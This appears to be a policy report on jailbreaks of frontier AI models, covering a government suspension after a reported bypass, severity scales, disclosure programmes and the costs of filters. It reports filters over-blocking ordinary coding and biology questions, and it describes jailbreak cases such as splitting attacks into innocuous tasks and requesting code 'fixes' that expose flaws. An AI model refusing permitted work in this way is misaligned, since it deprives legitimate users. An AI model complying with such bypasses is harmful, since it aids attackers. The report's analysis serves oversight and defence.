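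The results also don't show that the effort needed to find a jailbreak kept rising after 2025. Fable 5 is the only system in the table for which AISI reported no universal jailbreak, even after more than two days. This may reflect real progress, which Anthropic's own automated tests also suggest. But AISI warned against comparing its results across models, and it had not finished testing.

AISI doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. In 2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, a safeguard on a new closed model can give defenders at most a few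 months before attackers have a comparable model with no effective restrictions. To provide even that long, the safeguard has to keep out most attackers for months, including anyone who gets a jailbreak from an expert. AISI's tests measure only how long experts need to find a jailbreak.

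## What happened after release: the Fable 5 suspension and the rating of jailbreaks

Tests measure what invited attackers can do in a few days or weeks. Criminals, spies and hobbyists can take as long as they like, and a developer learns that they have succeeded only if it notices or someone reports it.

### Misuse by real attackers

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organizations. A few of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic said the group falsely presented its work as legitimate security testing and split it into small tasks, most of which Claude carried out with little supervision. Anthropic closed the accounts after it noticed the campaign.

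The case is a real example of harm done by combining requests that look harmless individually. It provides little evidence of how well Fable 5's cyber classifiers work, because Anthropic released them only in June 2026.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the terrorist organization Boko Haram reportedly trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attack plans, and that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks. These examples are good evidence that violent and criminal groups want to get past safeguards, but weak evidence of uplift, since they can also turn to manuals, experts and models without filters.

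Companies can report only the misuse they detect on their own services. Someone skilled enough to get past the classifiers may also know how to avoid attention afterward, so the most successful misuse may be the least likely to appear in a threat report. A year without reported cases could mean that the safeguards worked or that companies missed the misuse.

Investigators also need records. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can study and fix jailbreaks, and that this policy has lost it goodwill. If an attacker spreads a project over several months, those records may contain only the last part.

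Companies also choose what to publish. Describing an attacker they caught makes their monitoring look good, but an account of one they missed could be used as evidence in court. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from documenting their models' risks, because the records might later help prove negligence.

### The first public claim

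Shortly after Fable 5 came out, a prominent jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny said the model had given useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny posted screenshots and what was supposedly the model's system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation.

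Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Pliny had got past the model's trained refusals, which Anthropic called a known weakness of nearly all language models, but the classifiers run separately and were still working. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got dangerous material past the classifiers.

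The distinction is fair for biological weapons and serious cyberattacks, where Anthropic relies mostly on classifiers, but less convincing for a subject such as psychological manipulation, where trained refusals are the main protection. Anthropic was also using "jailbreak" more narrowly than it did a few weeks later, when it defined jailbreaks as unusual prompts that bypass a model's safeguards and counted safety training among those safeguards. By that definition, Pliny probably did find a jailbreak, though a minor one if Anthropic described the answers correctly.

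### What the Amazon researchers found

The finding that led to the suspension was much less elaborate. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, and most of what the public knows about the experiment comes from her. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The Amazon researchers collected open-source code with publicly cataloged flaws and wrote new code with deliberate flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review it for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to fix the code. Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that Fable 5 responded with patches, which the researchers turned by hand into scripts for testing them.

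A model has to find a flaw to repair it, so an attacker could read the repair to learn where the flaw was. Moussouris accepted this but denied that it was a bypass. Defenders need a model that will fix bugs, explain why the fix matters and write tests to confirm it, and she called this the most valuable thing AI can do for them. She also thought that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed", and that trying to fix it would only make the model worse for defense.

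In its first statement, Anthropic mentioned only the discovery of a few minor, already known flaws. On June 30, it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

In Anthropic's four categories of cyber request, fixing known flaws is benign and finding flaws that other tools can find is low-risk dual use. Writing code to exploit a flaw is high-risk dual use, which the classifiers are supposed to block.

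### From a phone call to a worldwide shutdown

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding first, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised it on a call with White House officials on Thursday, June 11. Two sources familiar with Amazon said the call had been scheduled to discuss something else. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), however, reports that Amazon called officials that night specifically to share its findings. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

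Amazon had no obvious reason to hurt Anthropic. It is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to its models, and the shutdown affected Amazon's own cloud customers (The Next Web, 2026). Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

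David Sacks, who advises the White House on technology, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," he wrote, according to The Next Web. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Both sides describe a demand to withdraw the model that Anthropic had not met when the order came, but they disagree about how much the government had told the company by then.

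The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Under US export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology counts as an export wherever that person is. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

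It is hard to see why the order covered Mythos 5. Amazon had found a way past the filters on Fable, the public version, but Mythos already had fewer filters and was available only to vetted organizations. Amazon's discovery gave the government no new reason to distrust those organizations, many of which were using Mythos to defend critical software.

The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a license for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never used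 one to keep a product from every foreigner.

Because of this secrecy, people speculated about the motive for the order. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, notes that the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Some observers saw the order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by publicly warning how dangerous Mythos was.

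### Two readings of the same finding

The government never made a technical case in public, so its reasoning has to be inferred from what officials told reporters. One official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models a national security threat because they did not reach the level of Mythos. On this view, the particular flaws that Fable 5 found hardly matter, because its filters are all that separates the public from Mythos and someone got past them within two days of release. A source familiar with the government's thinking also said that it would not have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the report as an isolated finding.

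Anthropic judged the finding by what the researchers had obtained. It tested other models on the same code and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. An attacker would therefore have gained nothing from Fable 5 that wasn't already available elsewhere.

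This is strong evidence about the Amazon report, but it does not address part of the government's worry. The researchers had used known and planted flaws, on which weaker models were always likely to do well. It remains unclear whether the same request, applied to unfamiliar code, would have led Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. In its account of the review, Anthropic does not describe testing the technique on such flaws.

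Outside specialists mostly agreed with Anthropic. About 100 security professionals, from companies including Nvidia, Google and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized it. According to Kahn, the signers argued that Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that taking them away from defenders was dangerous while Chinese models were improving. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber claims that Amazon's tests found the same behavior in every frontier model it tried, including Amazon's. This claim is unconfirmed, but if it is right, Amazon had evidence that its finding was not specific to Fable.

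The letter supports Anthropic on the suspension but undermines its reasons for restricting Fable 5 so heavily. If other models can do the same offensive work, strict filters on this one prevent little harm. Anthropic doesn't accept that premise, and says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model and that Fable 5 is safe to sell because its safeguards block that ability. Anthropic therefore has to expect governments to take seriously a report that the safeguards can be bypassed.

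Anthropic also objected to the standard of recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak. It said that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That is hard to dispute, because the UK's AISI has found at least a partial way past the safeguards of every system it has attacked. The government replied that only models at Mythos's level need such scrutiny, but the standard would also apply to other developers once they reach that level.

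On the published evidence, the finding was minor and the response was disproportionate. That judgment could change if the government released what it knew. For example, the other companies may have reported something worse. CNAS wrote that researchers at several of them had also jailbroken the model, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

### The review and the repaired classifier

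Anthropic spent the next two weeks going through the evidence with the government and Amazon. On June 26 the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was still limited to the approved US organizations (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*).

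In a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times beforehand and heard no objection, but had not been waiting for approval. Someone familiar with the episode called the result a "de-facto licensing regime".

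Fable 5 returned with a new classifier trained on the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it tested or how far the test prompts differed from Amazon's. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each was independent, a persistent user would have an even chance of getting at least one through after 69 tries. Anthropic's reassurance therefore depends on both the block rate and the claim that the leaked answers are harmless.

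Moussouris had predicted that a fix would make the model worse for defenders, and she was partly right, because the new classifier blocked more ordinary coding and debugging. In a later essay, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". The fix also enforced a restriction on vulnerability searches, which Anthropic relaxed in Fable 5.1, two months after the fix.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, examined the safeguards from before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". If they thought this of the original safeguards, the Commerce Department shut down a model that its own experts considered well protected. But Anthropic doesn't say how long CAISI tested the safeguards, what it tried or whether it got past them. Some press accounts have also made CAISI's assessment sound more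 specific than it was. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic did not claim that it had.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to give government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. It also said it would take part in a software vulnerability clearinghouse that President Trump created by executive order on June 2.

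### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The two sides had no shared way to express how bad a jailbreak was. In July Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
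- Breadth is how many kinds of target or attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. It is highest for public techniques and 0 for one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted person is keeping confidential.

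The sum of the scores determines a level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and assigns level 0, however broad, easy and well known the jailbreak is.

Assessors may raise the calculated level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they may not lower it. This prevents a developer from calculating an embarrassing score and then arguing for a lower one, though the developer can still choose low scores on the axes to begin with.

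Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because an attacker could have attacked a huge number of systems before anyone knew to repair them. If the same jailbreak produced the same answer today, the capability gain would be zero, and so would the level, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it.

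The level can fall like this, even though no one is allowed to lower a calculated score, because each assessment is done afresh using the tools available at the time.

The example also shows why the scale needs room for discretion. A technique that finds only Log4Shell scores 0 for breadth, one of the four axes, even though the 2021 version could be disastrous. Anthropic therefore lists a new, hard-to-find, critical flaw in common software as a reason to raise the level, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. It also allows a higher level when no repair is possible in the near term or when the jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with others.

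On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would rate at or near level 0, because weaker models could do the same. If such a scale had existed in June, the government and the company would at least have known what to test. They could still have disagreed about the rating, because assessors have to decide which alternatives count. A free scanner clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a rival model should count if it gives the same help only after someone jailbreaks it too. If it does, jailbreaks of two poorly guarded models could both get low ratings because each model provides the same help as the other.

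Anthropic's scale measures how much one jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, rather than the overall danger to the public. When a capable open-weight model appears, many jailbreaks will drop to lower levels because attackers have an easier route, even though the world is no safer. The scale is therefore useful for deciding how urgently a developer should repair a filter, but much less useful for judging whether society is prepared for cyberattacks.

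### Other ways to rate a jailbreak

CNAS had proposed four axes of its own on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. They overlap with Anthropic's, but CNAS intended them for governments and for any kind of dangerous request.

| Question | Anthropic and partners | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How many kinds of request does it unblock? | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, within or across fields |
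| How much does the answer matter? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Does it keep working through long tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much work does an attack still take? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| How easily can others get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 was unreliable on long tasks. Anthropic's scale has no direct way to record this, so an assessor would have to reflect it in the score for breadth or ease of weaponization. But the scale is better than CNAS's axes for rating a jailbreak that works only after many skilled retries, because it scores that effort directly.

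CNAS describes the ends of each axis but gives no points or formula, leaving officials to decide how to weight the axes. Two careful assessors could therefore agree about every axis and still disagree about the overall danger. The "unlocks" axis also combines how harmful an answer is with whether people could already get it elsewhere. A widely available weapons recipe is very harmful but gives people little they couldn't already find, so the assessor has to decide which matters more. CNAS recommends stronger responses to higher risks, from a simple patch to cutting off public access, but does not say what level of risk would justify cutting off access.

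CNAS's proposal about procedure would probably have made more difference in June. Under it, CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks and their variants, and test them on models from across the industry before the government decides what to do. Anthropic, which had the most to gain from the result, ran its comparison with weaker models itself. A government laboratory could have run the same comparison and published a conclusion that both sides had reason to believe.

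A third system gives almost the opposite answer about widespread weaknesses. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* publishes this formula for a score out of 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

*BV* is the share of tested AI companies whose models the technique affects, and *BM* is the share of models. The other two terms reflect how well it works across subjects and how dangerous the output is. A technique that works on every model from every company therefore gets at least 4 points, whatever it produces. On Anthropic's scale, by contrast, a technique rates lower if other models offer the same help. 0DIN's score is better for working out how many companies need to fix their models, and Anthropic's is better for estimating what an attacker gains from a particular vulnerability.

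Software security has had a similar scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for about two decades, and Resilient Cyber warns against repeating its history. Organizations used CVSS scores to decide what to repair first, although the basic score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing its repair deadlines on CVSS and uses a decision procedure that considers these factors. A jailbreak technique may likewise get the same score whether it is used on a customer-service chatbot or on an agent that controls a company's servers, although the risks are very different.

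The newsletter also doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies it rates. It prefers an independent owner such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is developing its own scoring system for AI. The newsletter's author has a stake in this as a founding member of that project, but the concern is sound. The Amazon dispute centered on capability gain, and a developer will usually have both the best data on capability gain and the strongest reason to score it low.

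### Why researchers struggle to report jailbreaks

A severity scale is useful only if developers hear about the jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that people who find dangerous ones often have nowhere safe to report them. Both have experience of the problem, Barton-Cooper as a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave as the head of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for their developers.

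They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from whatever vulnerability-reporting programs they have. Google suggests using the feedback buttons in its products, but these leave no room to describe a method, and Google doesn't promise a reply. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

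Google's defense is that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a reporting program is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's fix after the Amazon report partly supports their view because it took less than three weeks, but it covered one simple technique and increased false positives.

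OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programs for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply to join and sign nondisclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to discuss a jailbreak outside the program without its consent, even after it has fixed the problem. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, it is unclear whether the researcher who found it may warn the other companies. A researcher who refuses to sign can stay silent or publish, but publishing could give the method to someone who wants a weapon. Even looking for jailbreaks may violate a company's usage policy.

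The companies themselves also grade the reports. Anthropic awards bounties at its own discretion, using an internal rubric. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings and decide for themselves when to fix the problems.

### Proposals, and what has changed since July

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes right away. Nondisclosure agreements should keep harmful answers and exact prompts confidential, but let researchers inform governments and other affected companies, and describe their work in general terms after the flaw is fixed or a fixed period has passed. Developers should publish their grading rules and ideally let independent experts hear appeals. They should accept reports all year, on every serious kind of harm. They should also routinely share data on jailbreaks with one another, as some already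 can under an agreement brokered by the Frontier Model Forum.

In the longer term, an independent clearinghouse would receive the reports, grade them, warn every affected company at once and set a deadline for repairs, after which the researcher could publish. Software security has had something similar since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began passing vulnerability reports to the companies concerned. A company can ask the center for more time but can't block publication indefinitely.

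The Fable 5 suspension prompted the clearest improvement so far. When the model returned, Anthropic opened a program for reporting cyber jailbreaks in it. Anyone can submit a report without a nondisclosure agreement, publish the finding once they and Anthropic agree on the timing, and tell other companies whose models have the same weakness. The program doesn't pay, which may limit how much time experts give it. Anthropic has also begun to use the severity scale, and in September it based its claim about Fable 5.1's resistance to jailbreaks on the scale's top level.

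In July, researchers from several universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of flaws in AI systems to the CERT Coordination Center. As of early August, the project was at an early stage and depended on developers' willingness to respond.

Anthropic had not opened a similar program for biological and chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the government had shut down Fable 5 over cybersecurity, not biology. Secrecy is better justified in biology, because a company can repair its filter but cannot take back a weapon design that someone obtained before the repair. That is a good reason to keep the details of a biological jailbreak private for a long time, but it doesn't explain why a researcher should need Anthropic's permission to warn a government or another developer.

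## What the restrictions cost legitimate researchers, and whether vetted access helps

Filters on dual-use requests mostly stop people who mean no harm, because such people send nearly all the requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every million sessions are harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

harmful sessions stopped: 10 × 99% ≈ 10

harmless sessions stopped: 999,990 × 1% ≈ 10,000

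The filter correctly classifies 99% of harmful sessions and 99% of harmless ones, yet only about one in 1,000 of the sessions it stops is harmful. To improve that ratio much, the developer has to reduce false alarms, because the filter already catches nearly all attackers. Even if it wrongly flagged only 0.05% of harmless sessions, it would stop about 500 of them, or 50 for every harmful one.

A ratio like that can be worth accepting. If each wrongly stopped session costs its user $5 in lost time, again an invented figure, the 10,000 cost $50,000 in total. The filter is then worth using if stopping a harmful session prevents more than about $5,000 of expected harm. Blocking help with a pandemic pathogen easily prevents that much, but blocking help finding a well-known software flaw may not. The calculation also assumes that every wrongly stopped session costs the same, although blocking a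 homework question costs far less than blocking a week of vaccine research.

Nobody knows the actual false-positive rate for biology requests. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity and identified about 35 research efforts that might be concerning. Even after investigating, Anthropic could not be certain whether the people behind them intended harm or were doing legitimate science. Without knowing that, a company can't calculate an exact false-positive rate for such requests.

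### What Anthropic and others have measured

At launch, Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, or fewer than 50,000 per million. This figure includes all flags, even correct ones and those in the safety margin, so it is not a false-positive rate.

Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so the gap between their scores on a benchmark also gives a rough estimate of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding tasks, Anthropic reported 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a set of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The standard error for earlier models on that benchmark was 3.5 to 4.5 points, so the 0.7-point gap could easily be chance.

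The safeguards may hinder scientists in ways the September tests don't show. In most of those tests, an Opus model finished the tasks that the safeguards interrupted, so a block lowered the score only if that weaker model then failed. Anthropic also reports only Mythos's scores, not Fable 5.2's, on the specialized tests where the safeguards should matter most, such as designing proteins and rediscovering known software flaws.

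Independent testers had trouble telling which model they were testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that a flagged prompt sent through the API produced a refusal unless the tester had enabled a fallback to another model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the software recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer. To measure Fable 5's own performance, testers had to search the logs and remove the tasks Opus had completed.

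A blocked task can therefore count as a failure on one benchmark and, if another model completes it, as a success on another. Anthropic used both methods in its September results. It gave interrupted tasks a score of zero on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate a computer, but let Opus finish them on most other benchmarks. Researchers can't tell from such scores how often the filters would interrupt their own work.

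### Why the average hides the worst losses

Wybitul estimated from Anthropic's usage data that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Wybitul considers this burden minimal, which is fair across a developer's total traffic, but a virologist would encounter the requirement in nearly every working session. Refusing those questions outright would affect the same 0.85% of queries and make the model useless to the whole field.

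The same thing can happen with a figure like "fewer than 5%". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of sessions come from virologists and penetration testers, and that the filters interrupt 80% of theirs and 1% of everyone else's. The overall rate is

(1% × 80%) + (99% × 1%) ≈ 1.8%

The developer could truthfully report that fewer than one session in 50 was interrupted, even though most people in those two professions would have given up on the product. In its announcements, Anthropic breaks down its results by type of safeguard but not by profession.

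Individual complaints suggest the losses are concentrated in this way. *AI Waves 13* reports that Valentina Palmiotti, of IBM's X-Force security team, found that Fable refused anything even loosely connected with cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said the system treated a request for secure code as hacking rather than good engineering. The best-known case outside security is the question "What is protein?", which set off the biology filter in June. These anecdotes show that such blocks happened, but not how often, because people who run into trouble are much more likely to post about it than people who don't.

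### How the filters have loosened

Routine programming got worse before it got better. When Fable 5 returned on July 1, after the export controls, its new cyber classifier stopped more ordinary coding and debugging than the old one had. Since then Anthropic has reported only reductions:

| Change | Reported reduction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 compared with Fable 5, July | About 85% fewer cyber interventions | Anthropic's expectation |
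| Fable 5 biology update, August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Anthropic's tests across its products |
| Fable 5.1 compared with Fable 5, September | About 60% fewer cyber interventions | Average per Claude Code session |
| Fable 5.2 compared with Fable 5.1, November | About 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks | Early testing in three Anthropic products |

The figure for Opus 5 comes from SecurityWeek, and those for Fable 5.2 come from Help Net Security. If the two cyber reductions for Fable can be multiplied, 100 interventions on Fable 5 would have become 40 on Fable 5.1 and 16 on Fable 5.2. That is a big improvement for anyone who writes software, but the calculation is only approximate because Anthropic counted different things in September and November.

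There are other reasons not to treat these numbers as pure gains in accuracy. Anthropic measured the September reduction against the safeguards then running on Fable 5, so part of it may have undone the extra blocking that began in July. Anthropic also described the result as 60% fewer "false positives", but explained that part of it came from a decision to allow searches for vulnerabilities, which were often blocked intentionally under the old rules. Allowing these searches helps defenders a great deal, but this policy change does not mean the classifier got better at telling attackers from defenders.

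Anthropic has also described the 85% figure for biology in two different ways. In August, it presented the figure as a reduction in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, it said the filter fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. These could be very different quantities. Professional biologists need to know which is right, because their questions are not elementary.

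How much a block hinders researchers also depends on which model answers instead. Blocked biology requests went to Opus 4.8 in June but now go to the stronger Opus 5. Blocked cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic has since released two newer Opus models. Programmers who find Fable too strict can choose one of the newer models directly.

### What professional biologists still go without

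Anthropic says waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. Launching with the broad filter was a reasonable choice for most customers. Biologists kept the access they already had, since Opus still answered many of their questions, but they went without the new model while colleagues in other sciences used it.

The August update mainly helped patients, students and clinicians. Anthropic wrote at the time that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Three months later, Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security.

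Protein design is one example of what researchers could lose under restrictions. Many drugs work by attaching to a target in the body, so finding a molecule that binds tightly is an early step in developing them. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design binders for 12 targets, and outside organizations tested them in the laboratory. Nearly half the designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15%. A group that can afford to test 100 designs might therefore get close to 50 binders instead of 10 or 15. Anthropic chose the targets, and the typical rate comes from other people's projects, so the real advantage could be smaller.

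Cheaper models also have much of this ability. On another protein-design test, Anthropic reported 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. A protein designer would probably lose little by using Opus instead of Mythos, as long as Anthropic lifted the biology safeguards for her. For this kind of work, having the safeguards lifted matters more than having the best model. The difference between the models is larger in security, where Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of known flaws in a test and Opus 5.5 without safeguards rediscovered 81.3%.

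### How vetted access works

Trusted access schemes are meant to give such researchers the permission they need. Applicants must first belong to a profession the scheme covers. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is for security professionals and teams doing defensive work. Its Life Sciences Verification Program is for people doing professional research and development in biology.

The company then checks who the applicant is and what they want to do. OpenAI publishes some of its requirements in *Trusted access for biology research*. Applicants must have a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organization and the authority to apply for its users. Their research purpose must fit the organization's mission, and they must be willing to supply more documents on request. When Anthropic announced Fable 5.1, it said who its programs were for but not what evidence applicants would have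 to give.

Approval loosens only some restrictions. A biologist in Anthropic's program gets a version of Claude with safeguards adapted to professional research, but the filters on other subjects stay on, so she can't use her account to write exploits. The program covers Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos. In October, Anthropic introduced three tiers of cybersecurity access and moved the members of Project Glasswing into one called Specialized Access, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). All three tiers include its most capable models with reduced blocking.

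Monitoring continues after approval. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Its *Usage Policy* (2026) allows it to warn, slow down, suspend or cut off users it suspects of breaking the rules.

OpenAI's biology scheme appears narrower than Anthropic's. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. Before granting access, OpenAI considers how an institution governs its research, including its biosafety and security controls. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims.

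The cyber programs seem more alike. Liu, in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, describes applying to Anthropic's program after enrolling in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, and calls the two similar. One applicant's account is weak evidence, but it suggests that OpenAI's cyber program accepts individuals, unlike its biology program, which is for institutions.

Anthropic also helps defenders without vetting each of them. Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs, now runs on Mythos 5.2, and Claude Enterprise customers can use it without joining the verification program. The product limits what people can ask the model to do, so the company needs to know less about who they are. Biology has no obvious equivalent, because laboratory researchers ask for help with a much wider range of problems than finding flaws in code.

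### A finer-grained proposal

Wybitul's academic proposal would divide each field into more levels than the companies do. In its example for pathogen biology, anyone could ask about basic knowledge. Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method, would require proof of identity, and questions about the surface proteins of viruses would require a biosafety certificate. Experts would define the categories by splitting a dangerous activity into its parts, such as obtaining a pathogen, growing it, purifying it and running the equipment. They would then judge how often each part is used for harmless and harmful purposes.

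If a user lacked a required credential, the system would refuse the request and identify which one was missing. In doubtful cases, it could answer but keep more detailed records. Wybitul estimates that identity checks would cost less than $2 per user. Certificates would build on approvals that laboratories already need to work with dangerous pathogens.

The case for vetted access is strongest for requests that developers already refuse. Letting legitimate users get past a refusal by proving their credentials helps them and leaves nobody else worse off. It need not reduce safety, provided the checks keep out nearly all attackers. This argument doesn't apply to questions that models now answer freely. Requiring credentials for those might stop someone from learning to build a weapon through a series of small, innocent questions, but it would also burden everyone who now gets answers without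 them.

The system still has to recognize which category an answer belongs to. Wybitul suggests storing each category's knowledge in a separate module of the model. The system would check a user's credentials whenever a module became active. An attacker who avoided the check by keeping the module inactive would lose access to the knowledge in it. Nobody has built such a model. Ordinary classifiers could sort answers in the meantime, but they would still make the errors they make now.

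Anthropic's three cyber tiers are a step in this direction, but they grade only the user's access, while the proposal would also grade the knowledge. A scientist who needs one restricted technique could then qualify for it without a company having to decide whether to trust her with all of biology.

### Small, independent and foreign researchers

Institutional checks are easiest for large institutions to pass. OpenAI's biology requirements exclude anyone without an affiliation, however skilled or well intentioned, and requiring a service agreement puts small laboratories at a further disadvantage. A start-up with four employees may not have a biosafety officer to fill in the form. A developer can defend this on safety grounds, since an established institution supervises its staff and has a reputation to lose. But plenty of good security research comes from people working alone, and in biology,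 small companies would often gain most from a tool that replaces expensive specialists.

Money can offset part of the disadvantage. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a fund offering $35 million in credits to organizations that fix flaws in open-source software. Volunteers maintain much of that software and couldn't otherwise pay for large scans. But credits don't solve the problem for someone who fails the identity or affiliation check.

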